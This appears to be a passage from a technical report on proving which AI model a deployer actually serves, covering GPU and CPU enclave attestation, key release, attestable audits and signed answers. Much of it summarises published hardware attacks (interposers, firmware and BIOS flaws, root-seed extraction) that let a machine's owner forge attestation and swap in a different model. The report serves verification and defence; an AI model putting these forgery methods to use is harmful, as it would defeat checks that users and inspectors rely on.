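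These measurements cover the GPU's firmware and driver but not the weights, so a GPU that runs B gives the same measurements as one that runs A. The verifier learns about the weights from the processor's enclave. The GPU report shows that the enclave sent them to a genuine GPU in protected mode.

The two reports must also come from the same system, or the deployer could combine a processor report from one server with a GPU report from another. The measured software can guard against this by checking the GPU's report before it sends any weights across the link. Outside services can help with the remaining checks. Intel describes an arrangement in which its own service checks the processor and NVIDIA's checks the GPU, although each company is then checking its own chips.

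### What protection costs

Recent measurements give little support to the objection that enclaves are too slow for a commercial service. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of the same models with protection on and off, run on one server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor with TDX. Protection reduced the throughput of MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight.

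Standard serving software did much worse, losing 30 to 40% in some configurations. Most of that loss came from how the software sends work to the GPU. Protection adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction to start a calculation, and a poorly configured program sends many of them. In one synthetic test with 181 such instructions per step, protection made each step 2.4 times slower. Recording the whole sequence once and replaying it as a unit cut the slowdown to 4%. Training slows down more, by about 10 to 13% on eight GPUs.

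Loading is not a serious obstacle. The encrypted link carried about 10 gigabytes per second to each GPU, and a B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory. If all eight links ran at that speed, they could fill the server's GPU memory in under 20 seconds. However, the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example would not fit on one such server, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They also left out the time for attestation and starting the enclave, and they assumed the hardware was secure.

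### Unlocking the weights

A developer whose proprietary model runs on a customer's machines, such as a bank's, has its own reason to want attestation, because it wants to keep the customer from copying the model. With key release, the developer delivers A encrypted, and a key service gives the decryption key only to an enclave with an approved measurement.

NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for this in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. In outline, it works as follows:

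1. Software in the enclave contacts the key service and collects reports from the processor and the GPU.
2. The key service passes these to an attestation service, which compares them with reference values and the security policy. It may ask NVIDIA's or Intel's service to check the parts that concern their chips.
3. If the reports are acceptable, the enclave receives a token and uses it to request the key.
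4. The key service sends the key into the enclave, which decrypts A in protected memory.

In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the developer defines the approved measurements and the conditions for releasing the key. A key-release authority holds the reference values and applies the policy. The company operating the machines has to keep them running and launch the enclave correctly, but it never receives the key or the unencrypted weights. NVIDIA warns that the architecture does not protect against a compromised administrator at the key-release authority.

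The location of the key service therefore matters, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the policy and decrypt the weights. The developer could avoid that risk by running the service on its own machine, but it would then have to build a secure service and check the attestation reports correctly. The third option is to run the key service inside an enclave too, so the encryption key never leaves protected memory. A suspect deployer that administers the key service can approve an enclave of its own design and use that enclave to extract A.

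In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells enclave software, released the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that lets a developer sign the conditions under which its weights may be decrypted (Help Net Security, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026). The enclave first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The hardware attestation reports must cover that challenge, the enclave's measurement and a temporary public key, all for the same launch. The broker checks the certificates and the conditions, then encrypts the decryption key so that only that enclave can open it. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change.

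OPAQUE says it completed this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence, because it runs the broker and the enclave's logic in one ordinary program with invented reports. The 91 public tests likewise check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the GPU's cryptography. A developer has to test the standard on a customer's hardware to know whether it works there.

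### Who is protected

Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Help Net Security that the standard "protects the model from the customer". That helps the developer, but the bank's own clients need evidence that their questions reach the enclave running A. The bank can unlock A in an approved enclave and leave it idle while an ordinary server uses B to answer every question. The key broker's records will correctly show that an approved enclave received the key, but they can't show that anyone's question reached that enclave.

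Key release restricts which B the bank can run. Since the bank never sees A's weights unencrypted, it can't fine-tune A slightly or plant a backdoor in it. It has to start from another model, and the result will probably be easier to tell from A. When a laboratory serves its own model, key release doesn't provide even this benefit, because the laboratory already has the weights and writes the release policy itself.

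When OPAQUE announced TRACE in August 2026, it acknowledged that possessing the weights and controlling the machines doesn't prove that an approved model ran unmodified (OPAQUE, 2026). TRACE is a common format for evidence about what AI systems ran. It combines existing standards for attestation and software records so that different verifiers can read the same evidence. This makes the evidence easier to compare, but the strength of the evidence still depends on the hardware reports it contains.

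To be sure that A answers, a user needs an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs. In the first, the service provider decrypts the user's question and forwards it to the enclave. This still protects the weights, but the provider's ordinary software could send the question to B or rewrite the answer. In the second, the user's software checks the attestation report and encrypts the question with the enclave's public key, so only the enclave can decrypt it.

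The evidence applies to only one connection. An auditor who connects to an enclave with A cannot tell whether the deployer is sending other customers to B. Each customer's software therefore has to check the evidence itself and refuse to continue if the check fails, as Apple's devices do. This is harder for chat services on the web, because the deployer usually supplies the page that would perform the check and can supply one that always reports success. A separate program from a party the user trusts would avoid this problem.

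### Attestable Audits

A checkpoint's approval matters most to a user if it followed tests, and the user may want proof of those tests as well. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that links a model's test results to the answers it later gives. They designed a three-step protocol, assuming that the developer won't share its weights, that the auditor won't share its test questions with the developer, and that both depend on somebody else's computers.

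The optional first step produces a smaller copy of the model. The developer encrypts A and sends it to an enclave, which quantizes it and publishes an attestation containing the hashes of A and the copy. This is an alternative to Liu and Tsai's method of rebuilding quantized files bit for bit. The verifier doesn't need A, but has to trust the enclave and the program inside it.

In the second step, a new enclave receives the encrypted model from the developer and the encrypted test from the auditor. It runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the test code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. The enclave then publishes the overall score in a transparency log, with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

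In the third step, which serves users, the enclave downloads the earlier attestations and compares the hash they contain with that of the model it has loaded. If the deployer has supplied B, the hashes differ and the enclave stops. If they match, the user sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer with a new attestation that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. A user who receives a harmful answer can show it and the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

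Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, quantized to 4 bits, on CPUs in AWS's Nitro Enclaves. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and toxic responses. For comparison, they also ran the quantized model outside an enclave and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test |
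|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave was only about 10% slower than the same number of ordinary cores, but it cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because it needed a larger machine with part of it reserved for the host. The big difference is between processors and GPUs. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 200-token answer takes nearly two minutes. The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the four cores without an enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much.

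Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five. Asad and Grunseid's later results suggest that the enclave itself would now add only a few per cent, although nobody has shown this for the whole audit protocol. A model of this size would also not need the quantization that the prototype needed, which probably lowered the prototype's accuracy.

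In the prototype, AWS both operates the machines and signs the attestations. This helps a verifier who distrusts a deployer renting from AWS, because the deployer has neither the hardware nor the signing key. It would do little to protect against AWS itself. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating each step on enclaves from different vendors, so that verifiers can choose which vendor's attestation to trust. But each added technology would also hold the secret weights and test data, so a flaw in any one could expose both.

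### A proposed chain from training data to answers

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, proposes signing every answer a model gives but does not require an enclave to make the signatures. It defines a series of signed records, each containing a hash of the one before. The first covers the training data, the next covers the weights, and an optional one covers a quantized copy. A deployment record then links the hash of the weights to the public key used to verify the signatures on the model's answers. The draft is dated March 2026, is due to expire that October, and is not an adopted standard.

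For each answer, the serving software signs a short record that includes:

- the hashes of the prompt and the answer
- the hash of the deployed weights
- the time, a nonce and a sequence number

The user finds the public key on the provider's website and verifies the signature. An auditor can follow the hashes back through the deployment record to the weights and the training data.

Sharif lists providers that silently substitute a cheaper model among the threats the draft addresses. But the provider holds the root key, which signs the keys for weights and deployments. It can write a deployment record with model A's hash, give the matching signing key to a server that runs model B, and sign every answer from B as an answer from A. An auditor would find every signature and hash in the chain correct. Sharif recognises that someone who compromises the root key could forge the whole chain, and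 recommends keeping that key in an HSM. This would not restrain the provider itself.

The deployment record has a field for a hardware attestation, the only part the provider can't write on its own, but the draft's steps for verifying the chain don't include checking it. The draft also doesn't require the attestation to cover the key that signs the answers. The fix follows from the method described above. The enclave should generate the answer-signing key itself and include both that key and $h_W$ in its report. The evidence about the weights would then come from the chip, and the provider's signature on the deployment record would add accountability.

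Even without this repair, signed answers could later serve as evidence. If a former employee or a court order revealed that B had been running, the answers would be evidence that the provider had signed thousands of false statements, each tied to a particular customer and time. This may deter a company with assets and a reputation, but it depends on somebody discovering B.

### What a correct report leaves open

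Even if the hardware has no flaws and the verifier checks everything, the measurement describes the software only at launch. A new nonce proves that the report is recent, but the measurement does not change while the enclave runs. If the serving software has a bug that lets a specially written prompt overwrite memory, the deployer can start the enclave with A and then use the prompt to alter the weights. Later reports would still contain the hash of A.

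The deployer is well placed to find such a bug, since it can study the software for as long as it likes and send the enclave any input. Small changes to the weights may be enough, as the bit flips in *PrisonBreak* showed. The enclave can rehash its weights at intervals, and the program that does this is harder for the deployer to replace than it would be on an ordinary host. But a bug that lets the deployer change the weights may also let it change that program. Schnabl and colleagues start a new enclave with blank memory for each user session, so the deployer would have to repeat the attack every time.

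Approved software can also allow a substitution even if it has no bugs. It might let administrators log in remotely, pass answers to an outside program for editing, or load an adapter (a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour) without hashing it. A verifier that accepts the measurement of such software has in effect accepted B along with A. NVIDIA likewise says its architecture does not protect against malicious software supplied by the model's provider or vulnerable serving code.

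Somebody has to read the source code, and the program in the enclave has to match it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to inspect the source, and they warn that a single party controlling the build can undermine the result. They prefer a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the program and compares its copy with the published one. Where that isn't possible, specialists can analyse the compiled program, or the parties can use one that a trusted outsider has already checked. They also advise removing every component the enclave doesn't need, because each one adds code to examine and another supplier to trust.

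Remote attestation requires trust in the hardware vendor, however carefully the other parties work. A verifier who relies on SEV-SNP trusts AMD to keep its root keys safe, build chips without backdoors and write sound firmware. A verifier of NVIDIA's GPUs also relies on NVIDIA for the reference values, which the company creates when it builds the driver and the VBIOS and then hosts centrally, according to the *Introduction* to its reference service. Gu and colleagues found much of the system closed and poorly documented, and had to infer the roles of some components from patents and intercepted traffic. A match with NVIDIA's values shows that the GPU runs the code NVIDIA released, which outsiders mostly can't inspect. An inspectorate would have particular reason to worry about this if it suspected a state with authority over the vendor.

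AMD's design also depends on whoever physically hosts the machine not attacking the chip or the wires to its memory. Asad and colleagues note that in a cloud this is usually the same company whose software the design treats as hostile. A customer of a large cloud company may accept that, since the company has much to lose and little interest in the customer's model. When the deployer owns the servers, the verifier has to trust the party it is trying to check. Researchers have already forged attestation reports using machines they physically held. A verifier needs separate evidence, such as an ownership certificate, to know who has the machine.

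## How the owner of a machine can forge its attestation

A deployer can pass off B as A by launching its own enclave with B inside, as long as the report gives the measurement of the approved software. It doesn't have to break into anyone else's enclave. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams produced false reports of this kind, or obtained the keys to sign them, on Intel and AMD servers. Some teams fitted cheap equipment to the memory, and others changed only the server's software and firmware.

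A machine's owner can get a false attestation report by copying a key that the chip vendor certifies and signing the report with it, or by altering the stored measurement and letting the genuine chip sign it. A copied key is more useful because the owner can sign with it on any computer.

### Encryption that repeats itself

An enclave's data mostly sits in memory modules outside the processor, so it has to travel over wires on the circuit board. The processor encrypts it first. Ideally, encrypting the same value twice would give two different results, but current server processors compute something like

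$$c = E_K(a, m)$$

where $m$ is the data, $a$ is its address in memory and $K$ is a secret key. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext $c$. Someone watching the wires can't decrypt $c$ directly but can see when a value recurs. If only a few values are possible, the observer can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values.

This design is called deterministic encryption. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, calls it a step back from Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers. Intel made the change to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

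Two attacks published in autumn 2025 exploited this weakness with an interposer, a circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only read the memory traffic, while Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also altered it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the Battering RAM board behaved normally during the server's start-up checks and later redirected protected addresses, which let the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or restore its old contents. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers at $50 to $1,000, and KU Leuven says the Battering RAM board cost less than 50 euros.

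Intel acknowledged that either method could expose the attestation keys of SGX, its older enclave technology, which protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. Battering RAM also broke AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel told customers to protect their machines physically and noted that some processors have an extra memory-encryption feature. The Battering RAM team confirmed that no software or firmware update could remove the flaw, according to Kovacs at SecurityWeek.

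WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, an older generation of memory. TEE.fail broke servers with DDR5 memory and servers with Intel's TDX, within weeks of TechRadar suggesting that both would be less exposed to these methods. An earlier study had put the cost of equipment for reading memory traffic at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand instruments, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

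The team extracted a provisioning certification key, which an Intel server uses to certify its attestation keys, from the leakage of a single signing operation. Intel's attestation status for the machine was fully up to date, so a verifier that required the latest patches would still have trusted it. With this key, the team could certify its own attestation keys and sign a TDX or SGX report about any software, on any computer.

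With TEE.fail, the owner of a single Intel server can therefore get a certified key outside any real chip without the vendor's help.

The result on AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a standard cryptographic library running inside an enclave on a recent AMD processor, but not AMD's attestation key. The processor had a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but an interposer bypasses it by reading the wires directly. An enclave's secret key, $sk_E$, could leak in the same way, which would let the deployer show users a genuine report about A while answering them from B.

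Intel told the team that a microcode update couldn't change the memory encryption of existing processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

### How TEE.fail got past NVIDIA's check

Chuang and colleagues took a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer and presented it as if it came from their own. They did not extract a key from an NVIDIA chip.

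The researchers told SecurityWeek that breaking the processor's enclave also breaks GPU attestation. A false Intel report gives the verifier no evidence that trustworthy software checked the GPU, so the team could pair it with a true report about a GPU elsewhere.

They tested this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running programs in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks, and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no enclave protection. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the team as saying that attackers can use extracted keys to run AI workloads this way.

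A deployer could use the same method to serve B from ordinary GPUs. It would need one genuine GPU in protected mode to supply reports, but that GPU would not have to handle any user requests. The reports would have a valid NVIDIA signature and show firmware that matches the reference values, but they would describe a different GPU from the one serving the user.

### Old data that still decrypts

Even if encryption never produced the same ciphertext twice, an owner could still feed the processor old data. An old ciphertext decrypts correctly, and the processor treats the result as current unless it can check that the block of memory holds the last value written there, a property called freshness.

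A Merkle tree over the whole memory, with its root stored on the chip, would let the processor detect an old block. But every write changes the root, so the processor has to update the tree each time. With blocks of 64 bytes, 512 megabytes of memory has $2^{23}$ blocks and 1 terabyte has $2^{34}$, so a simple binary tree would grow from 23 levels to 34. Wider trees and caching reduce the work, but the extra memory traffic still slows a server. Intel's and AMD's current server enclaves don't check freshness.

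DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, exploits this omission. Its interposer discards chosen writes, so the processor keeps using the old data. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, put the parts for each interposer system at $159 when building ten, excluding labour and development. Someone can install it in minutes, and the attack then runs entirely in software. The attacker must also control the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer) and either the operating system or the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines). A deployer that owns its servers has all of this.

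DDR5 blocked the redirection method that Battering RAM used. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers consider DDRop the first interposer attack to alter what a DDR5 server reads from memory, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Earlier DDR5 interposers only observed memory traffic. They also had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice than DDRop's interposer, which runs at full speed.

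On TDX, the team launched its own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. The attack worked every time and did not require a bug in the trusted software.

TDX has two integrity modes. The default, logical integrity, let the team interfere with other customers' virtual machines as well. For example, they could switch a victim's machine into debug mode and copy its memory. Each attempt to switch modes had a 50% chance of success. The stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, detects changes made under a different encryption key, which stops one customer's machine from altering another's. But a deployer that falsifies its own enclave's measurement works under that enclave's key, so De Meulemeester and colleagues list the forged measurement as working in both modes.

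Suppose the deployer uses this method to launch B. Let $D_A$ be the measurement of the approved software and $h_A$ the hash of A's weights. In the simplified notation used earlier for AMD's reports, the verifier receives

$$\rho = \mathrm{Sign}_{AK}\big(D_A,\ \text{settings},\ \text{firmware version},\ H(pk_E \,\|\, h_A \,\|\, r)\big)$$

The attestation passes every check, even though model B will answer instead of model A. The certificates lead to the vendor's root, and the signature is valid because a real chip made it. The measurement is the expected one, debugging is off, and the firmware is current. The nonce is fresh, and the public key belongs to the enclave that will answer. But the deployer wrote the loader and inserted $h_A$, so the measurement only appears to show that an honest loader hashed A.

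DDRop has more limited effects on AMD's SEV-SNP, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The article also reports that Intel and AMD accept the findings but place the attack outside their threat models. The researchers published the board designs and code, which greatly reduces the cost of development, the main expense of repeating the work.

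### Attacks without opening the machine

AMD promises that SEV-SNP will withstand a hostile hypervisor and BIOS. The Fabricked attack, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026, defeated that protection without physical access.

SEV-SNP keeps a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. When the server starts, AMD's security processor fills in this table, and the BIOS sets the routes that data takes around the chip. The BIOS should then lock those settings, but *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that the security processor did not verify the lock. A malicious BIOS could leave the settings open and divert the security processor's writes, so that part of the table stayed empty and the hypervisor could change data that the table should have protected.

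The researchers started a harmless virtual machine and saved its measurement. They then started an altered one, put the saved measurement in its record, and received a report that matched the harmless machine. This worked every time. In the running example, the harmless machine would contain the approved software and the altered one would serve B.

The deployer can also use Fabricked without falsifying the measurement. It can launch the approved software with A, let users check the report, and then turn on debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read and write the enclave's memory. Turning on debug mode took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds in 1,006 trials. The deployer could then overwrite A's weights before they reach the GPU, or change the program that sends them there.

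Schlüter and colleagues used a motherboard that accepts a modified BIOS. Some manufacturers block such changes, but this is a weak defence against an owner, who can choose the board. Large cloud companies often design their own boards.

AMD fixed Fabricked in firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 5.9 and describes the attacker as a local user with administrator privileges, which a deployer always has. It says the flaw affects some Zen 5 products, but it also lists fixes for processors based on the older Zen 3 and Zen 4 designs. The main server fixes date from November and December 2025, several months before AMD published the bulletin.

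In November 2026, many of the same researchers published Mior, an attack that exploits a separate flaw in how SEV-SNP starts up. XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains that the attack diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so the start-up checks pass while critical protections remain unset. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card, but no equipment on the memory wires.

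The team again gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team also turned on debug mode in all 1,000 attempts. They tested only one processor, the Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable too, but they had no suitable machine to test.

AMD lists August 2026 enclave firmware as a mitigation for Mior and planned to send the wider platform update to server makers in December, after which customers have to get a new BIOS from their server maker. The same group's *Staleus* attack (XCA, 2026) also gave a malicious hypervisor read and write access inside a fully attested enclave. Several distinct flaws in one mechanism within about a year suggest that a verifier should expect more, but also show that independent researchers can find them and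 AMD can repair at least some.

### AMD's chain of versioned keys

A firmware patch helps verifiers only if the attestation report shows which firmware the chip is running. Older versions of AMD's enclaves used the same key for every firmware version. An owner could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key and sign a report that appeared to come from the newest version. SEV-SNP was meant to prevent this by giving each version a different key.

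Each chip has its own secret root seed. Firmware components have security version numbers from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the chip computes a chain of seeds

$$T_{255} = \text{root seed}, \qquad T_{v-1} = H(T_v)$$

where $H$ is a one-way hash function. Code built into the chip gives firmware of version $v$ the seed $T_v$, from which the later stages derive the attestation key. For version 4, the chip hashes the root seed 251 times.

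If a flaw in version 4 lets the owner steal $T_4$, the owner can hash it to get $T_3$ and every earlier seed, but getting $T_5$ would require reversing $H$. AMD can therefore release version 5, and a verifier that rejects older versions is safe from the stolen seed. Bellare and Miner's forward-secure signatures work in the opposite direction, protecting earlier keys from a thief.

Anyone who has the root seed, which is at the top of the chain, can compute the key for every firmware version, including versions AMD has not released yet. Requiring up-to-date firmware then gives the verifier no protection, because the owner can sign whatever version number the verifier demands.

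*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) showed how to extract this seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, using software alone. The attack combined two flaws. The first lets the owner run its own code on the chip's security processor by returning to old firmware. AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021 and raised the firmware's version number in response. That protected against the first flaw by itself, because the old firmware received only an old seed. The second flaw was that the fuses holding the root seed lacked write protection. The chip blocked reads of the seed, but an owner who could write to the fuses could work out what they contained.

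Other researchers had obtained such seeds by disturbing the chip's power supply, which usually requires opening the server. Shen and Qin removed that requirement. Their attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware in its flash memory, which an administrator can often do remotely.

AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on a flaw that was already public. This isn't reassuring, because a Milan chip's built-in start-up code can't be changed and will always accept the old firmware. An owner can therefore reload that firmware and exploit the first flaw at any time. AMD designed its versioned keys to make this rollback harmless, but the second flaw defeats them.

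Shen and Qin tested an EPYC 7413. They did not extract root seeds from later generations, which block the first flaw by checking the decrypted firmware. Each chip has a different seed, but the deployer needs only one. It can buy a single Milan server, extract the seed and sign reports about A for a whole fleet that runs B. A verifier might notice that many supposedly separate servers use the same chip's identity, but not if the service shows each user only one report.

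### Which flaws a patch can fix

The table sets out what each attack needed and what it gave the machine's owner.

| Attack | Access and cost | Missing guarantee | What the owner gets | Vendor's answer and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Interposer, up to $1,000 | Encryption that doesn't repeat | SGX attestation keys | Out of scope; needs different memory encryption |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Interposer, under 50 euros | Encryption that doesn't repeat; freshness | Access to protected memory, including SGX attestation keys | Out of scope; no software or firmware fix |
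| TEE.fail, 2025 | Interposer, under $1,000 | Encryption that doesn't repeat | Intel certification key; keys inside AMD enclaves; a way round NVIDIA's attestation | Intel can't fix it with microcode; AMD plans no fix |
| DDRop, 2026 | Interposer, $159 in parts, plus host software and BIOS | Freshness | False TDX measurement in both integrity modes | Out of scope; no simple software fix |
| Fabricked, 2026 | Hypervisor and BIOS | A check that routing settings are locked | False AMD measurement; access to enclave memory | Firmware fixes from late 2025 |
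| Milan root seed, 2026 | Host software and firmware | Write protection for the seed | AMD attestation keys for every firmware version | AMD sees no need to act; affected chips stay exposed |
| Mior, 2026 | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device | Protection of start-up writes from diversion | False AMD measurement; access to enclave memory | Enclave firmware in August; platform update planned for December |

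For Fabricked and Mior, the verifier can require patched firmware. A deployer that wants to forge reports has no reason to install an update, so the verifier has to reject any report with a firmware version below the minimum. AMD publishes this minimum for each processor family, such as 0x1C for the 9004 series and 0x5 for the newer 9005 series.

The bulletin also gives a minimum version for Milan, which AMD sells as the 7003 series. AMD has fixed Fabricked on Milan, but a remote verifier can no longer confirm that a particular Milan server has the fix, because with Shen and Qin's attack the server's owner could use the root seed to sign a report with the right version number. It is therefore sensible to stop accepting reports from Milan.

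A patch also can't restore trust in attestation reports made before it. The Fabricked team told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, and the first fix followed in late November. If an auditor kept a report from that September as proof that A was running, it is now weaker evidence, because someone who had found the flaw independently could have forged it.

The owner of a machine can also learn of flaws before verifiers do. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers have to learn of a flaw before their customers do so that they can install the patch, even though the provider may be the attacker. A deployer that runs its own data centres is in the same position. It could receive advance notice of a flaw and exploit it on its own machines before the public learns of it.

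### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD both say that their server enclaves are not meant to resist physical attacks. This is reasonable for customers who rent from a large cloud company and trust it not to tamper with the hardware. Ensuring that a terabyte of memory always returns the latest data written to it would slow their workloads, which many of them don't want.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and is outside the company's threat model, but AMD still released firmware against it in December 2025 as an additional defence. Interposer attacks are harder to defend against because they exploit a weakness in the memory encryption itself.

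The vendors exclude physical attacks, which are the central threat when the deployer owns the building. The DDRop paper suggests that attackers might get access through data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery or legal compulsion, which are all ways to reach someone else's machine. A suspect deployer already has access, and its own security staff will keep others out while it works. A verifier who treats the attestation report as proof against the owner is therefore relying on a guarantee the vendors never made.

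Chuang and colleagues found blockchain projects that already make this mistake, letting anyone join with a machine in any location if it presents a trusted attestation. They attacked BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum system that handles millions of dollars a month and uses TDX so that participants don't have to trust the operator. A malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit from seeing transactions in advance, without being detected.

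A laboratory with its own data centres has all the access it needs for these attacks. One that rents ordinary virtual machines controls neither the physical server nor its BIOS and hypervisor, so it can't use any of the attacks unless the cloud company helps or someone else supplies a stolen key. Attestation from a rented machine remains fairly strong evidence, as long as the verifier requires current firmware and rejects Milan processors.

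When a developer's encrypted weights run on a bank's servers, a forged attestation report is worse for the developer than a false label, because it also lets the bank get the decryption key. The key service relies on the report, so it will send the key to an enclave that the bank has designed to leak it. The bank can then alter the weights slightly and serve a modified model that is much harder to tell from the original than a different model would be.

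An owner using TEE.fail can also evade inspectors by fitting the interposer between visits, copying the key and removing the equipment. Inspectors who later open the server will find nothing unusual, but the key will still work. DDRop doesn't give the owner a key to reuse, but its board takes only minutes to fit. Schnabl and colleagues suggest using several vendors. Asking for reports from both Intel and AMD machines, for example, would make the owner defeat two designs. This would barely inconvenience a large company or a state, because attacks on both designs have been published and the equipment is cheap.

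Vendors can build chips that resist their owners when customers will pay for them. In November 2026 AMD announced a family of tamper-resistant chips for uses such as defence systems and data-centre networking, with a second layer of silicon that detects physical attacks and stops the chip from starting. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD says tamper-resistant doesn't mean tamper-proof. SEV-SNP runs on AMD's server processors, which are not part of this family. The added layer also protects the back of the chip, whereas an interposer sits on the wires between the processor and its memory. To resist its owner, a server would also need to detect changes to the data on those wires, including when someone replaces current data with an older copy.

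## Proving who holds the machine and whether it was opened

An attestation report identifies a chip and the software it started, but not the server's location. For example, Google publishes the firmware that its protected virtual machines start with. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, points out that anyone can boot this firmware on a server in a basement. The resulting Intel report looks exactly like one from a Google data centre.

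A deployer could therefore tell users that A runs in a well-guarded cloud while running B on its own servers, where it can forge the report. To rule this out, a verifier needs a further statement from someone who knows both where the server is and who can open it.

### Tying a chip to an owner

Each Intel server includes a platform ID in its attestation evidence. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) scheme, someone signs a statement that the platform with this ID belongs to a named organisation, and the verifier checks that the IDs match. The signer is the owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager, never Intel, according to *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026). The verifier has to decide which signers to trust and get their root certificates separately.

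Old endorsements are a weakness because the scheme cannot revoke them individually. Intel's tool makes each endorsement valid for five years by default. If a cloud company sold a two-year-old server to the deployer, the endorsement could describe the server as the cloud company's for another three years. Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset when a server changes hands, which creates a new platform ID and makes the old endorsements useless. The seller should do the reset before handing over the server, since a dishonest buyer would skip it.

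AMD offers a signing key that identifies the machine's owner. Each AMD chip normally signs reports with its own key, but a registered cloud company can install one that AMD issues to that company. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) specifies that this key is unique to a cloud company and firmware version, and that its certificate contains the company's identifier. Because the key isn't unique to a chip, someone who copied it from one server could probably sign reports for many of the company's other servers.

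AMD's keys are meant for cloud companies, and Intel's endorsements work only on Intel processors. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a method that any organisation can use on Intel, AMD or Arm processors. The organisation signs an ordinary certificate containing each processor's chip ID, and can revoke it without waiting for the vendor. In tests, the extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on Intel's TDX and 5.5 on the older SGX. The Arm tests used an emulator because no suitable hardware was available.

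This check also limits the use of stolen attestation keys. The vendor's certificate links a key to the chip it came from, so a key from the deployer's own server can't pass for one from a cloud company's server. On AMD machines, the verifier should take the chip ID from AMD's certificate, because someone with the key could write any ID into the report.

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) supplements the enclave's signed report with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records and signs hashes of the software a computer starts. The cloud company certifies the TPM. Some measurements, such as those of the operating system's kernel, appear in both reports, so the verifier can check that they match. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (*Proof of Cloud*, 2025) designed DCEA to stop an operator from combining reports from different machines. They built it on Intel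 servers in Google's cloud and say AMD's reports lack some of the measurements it needs. DCEA is also slower. Sakurai cites about 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM's report and 550 for a physical one.

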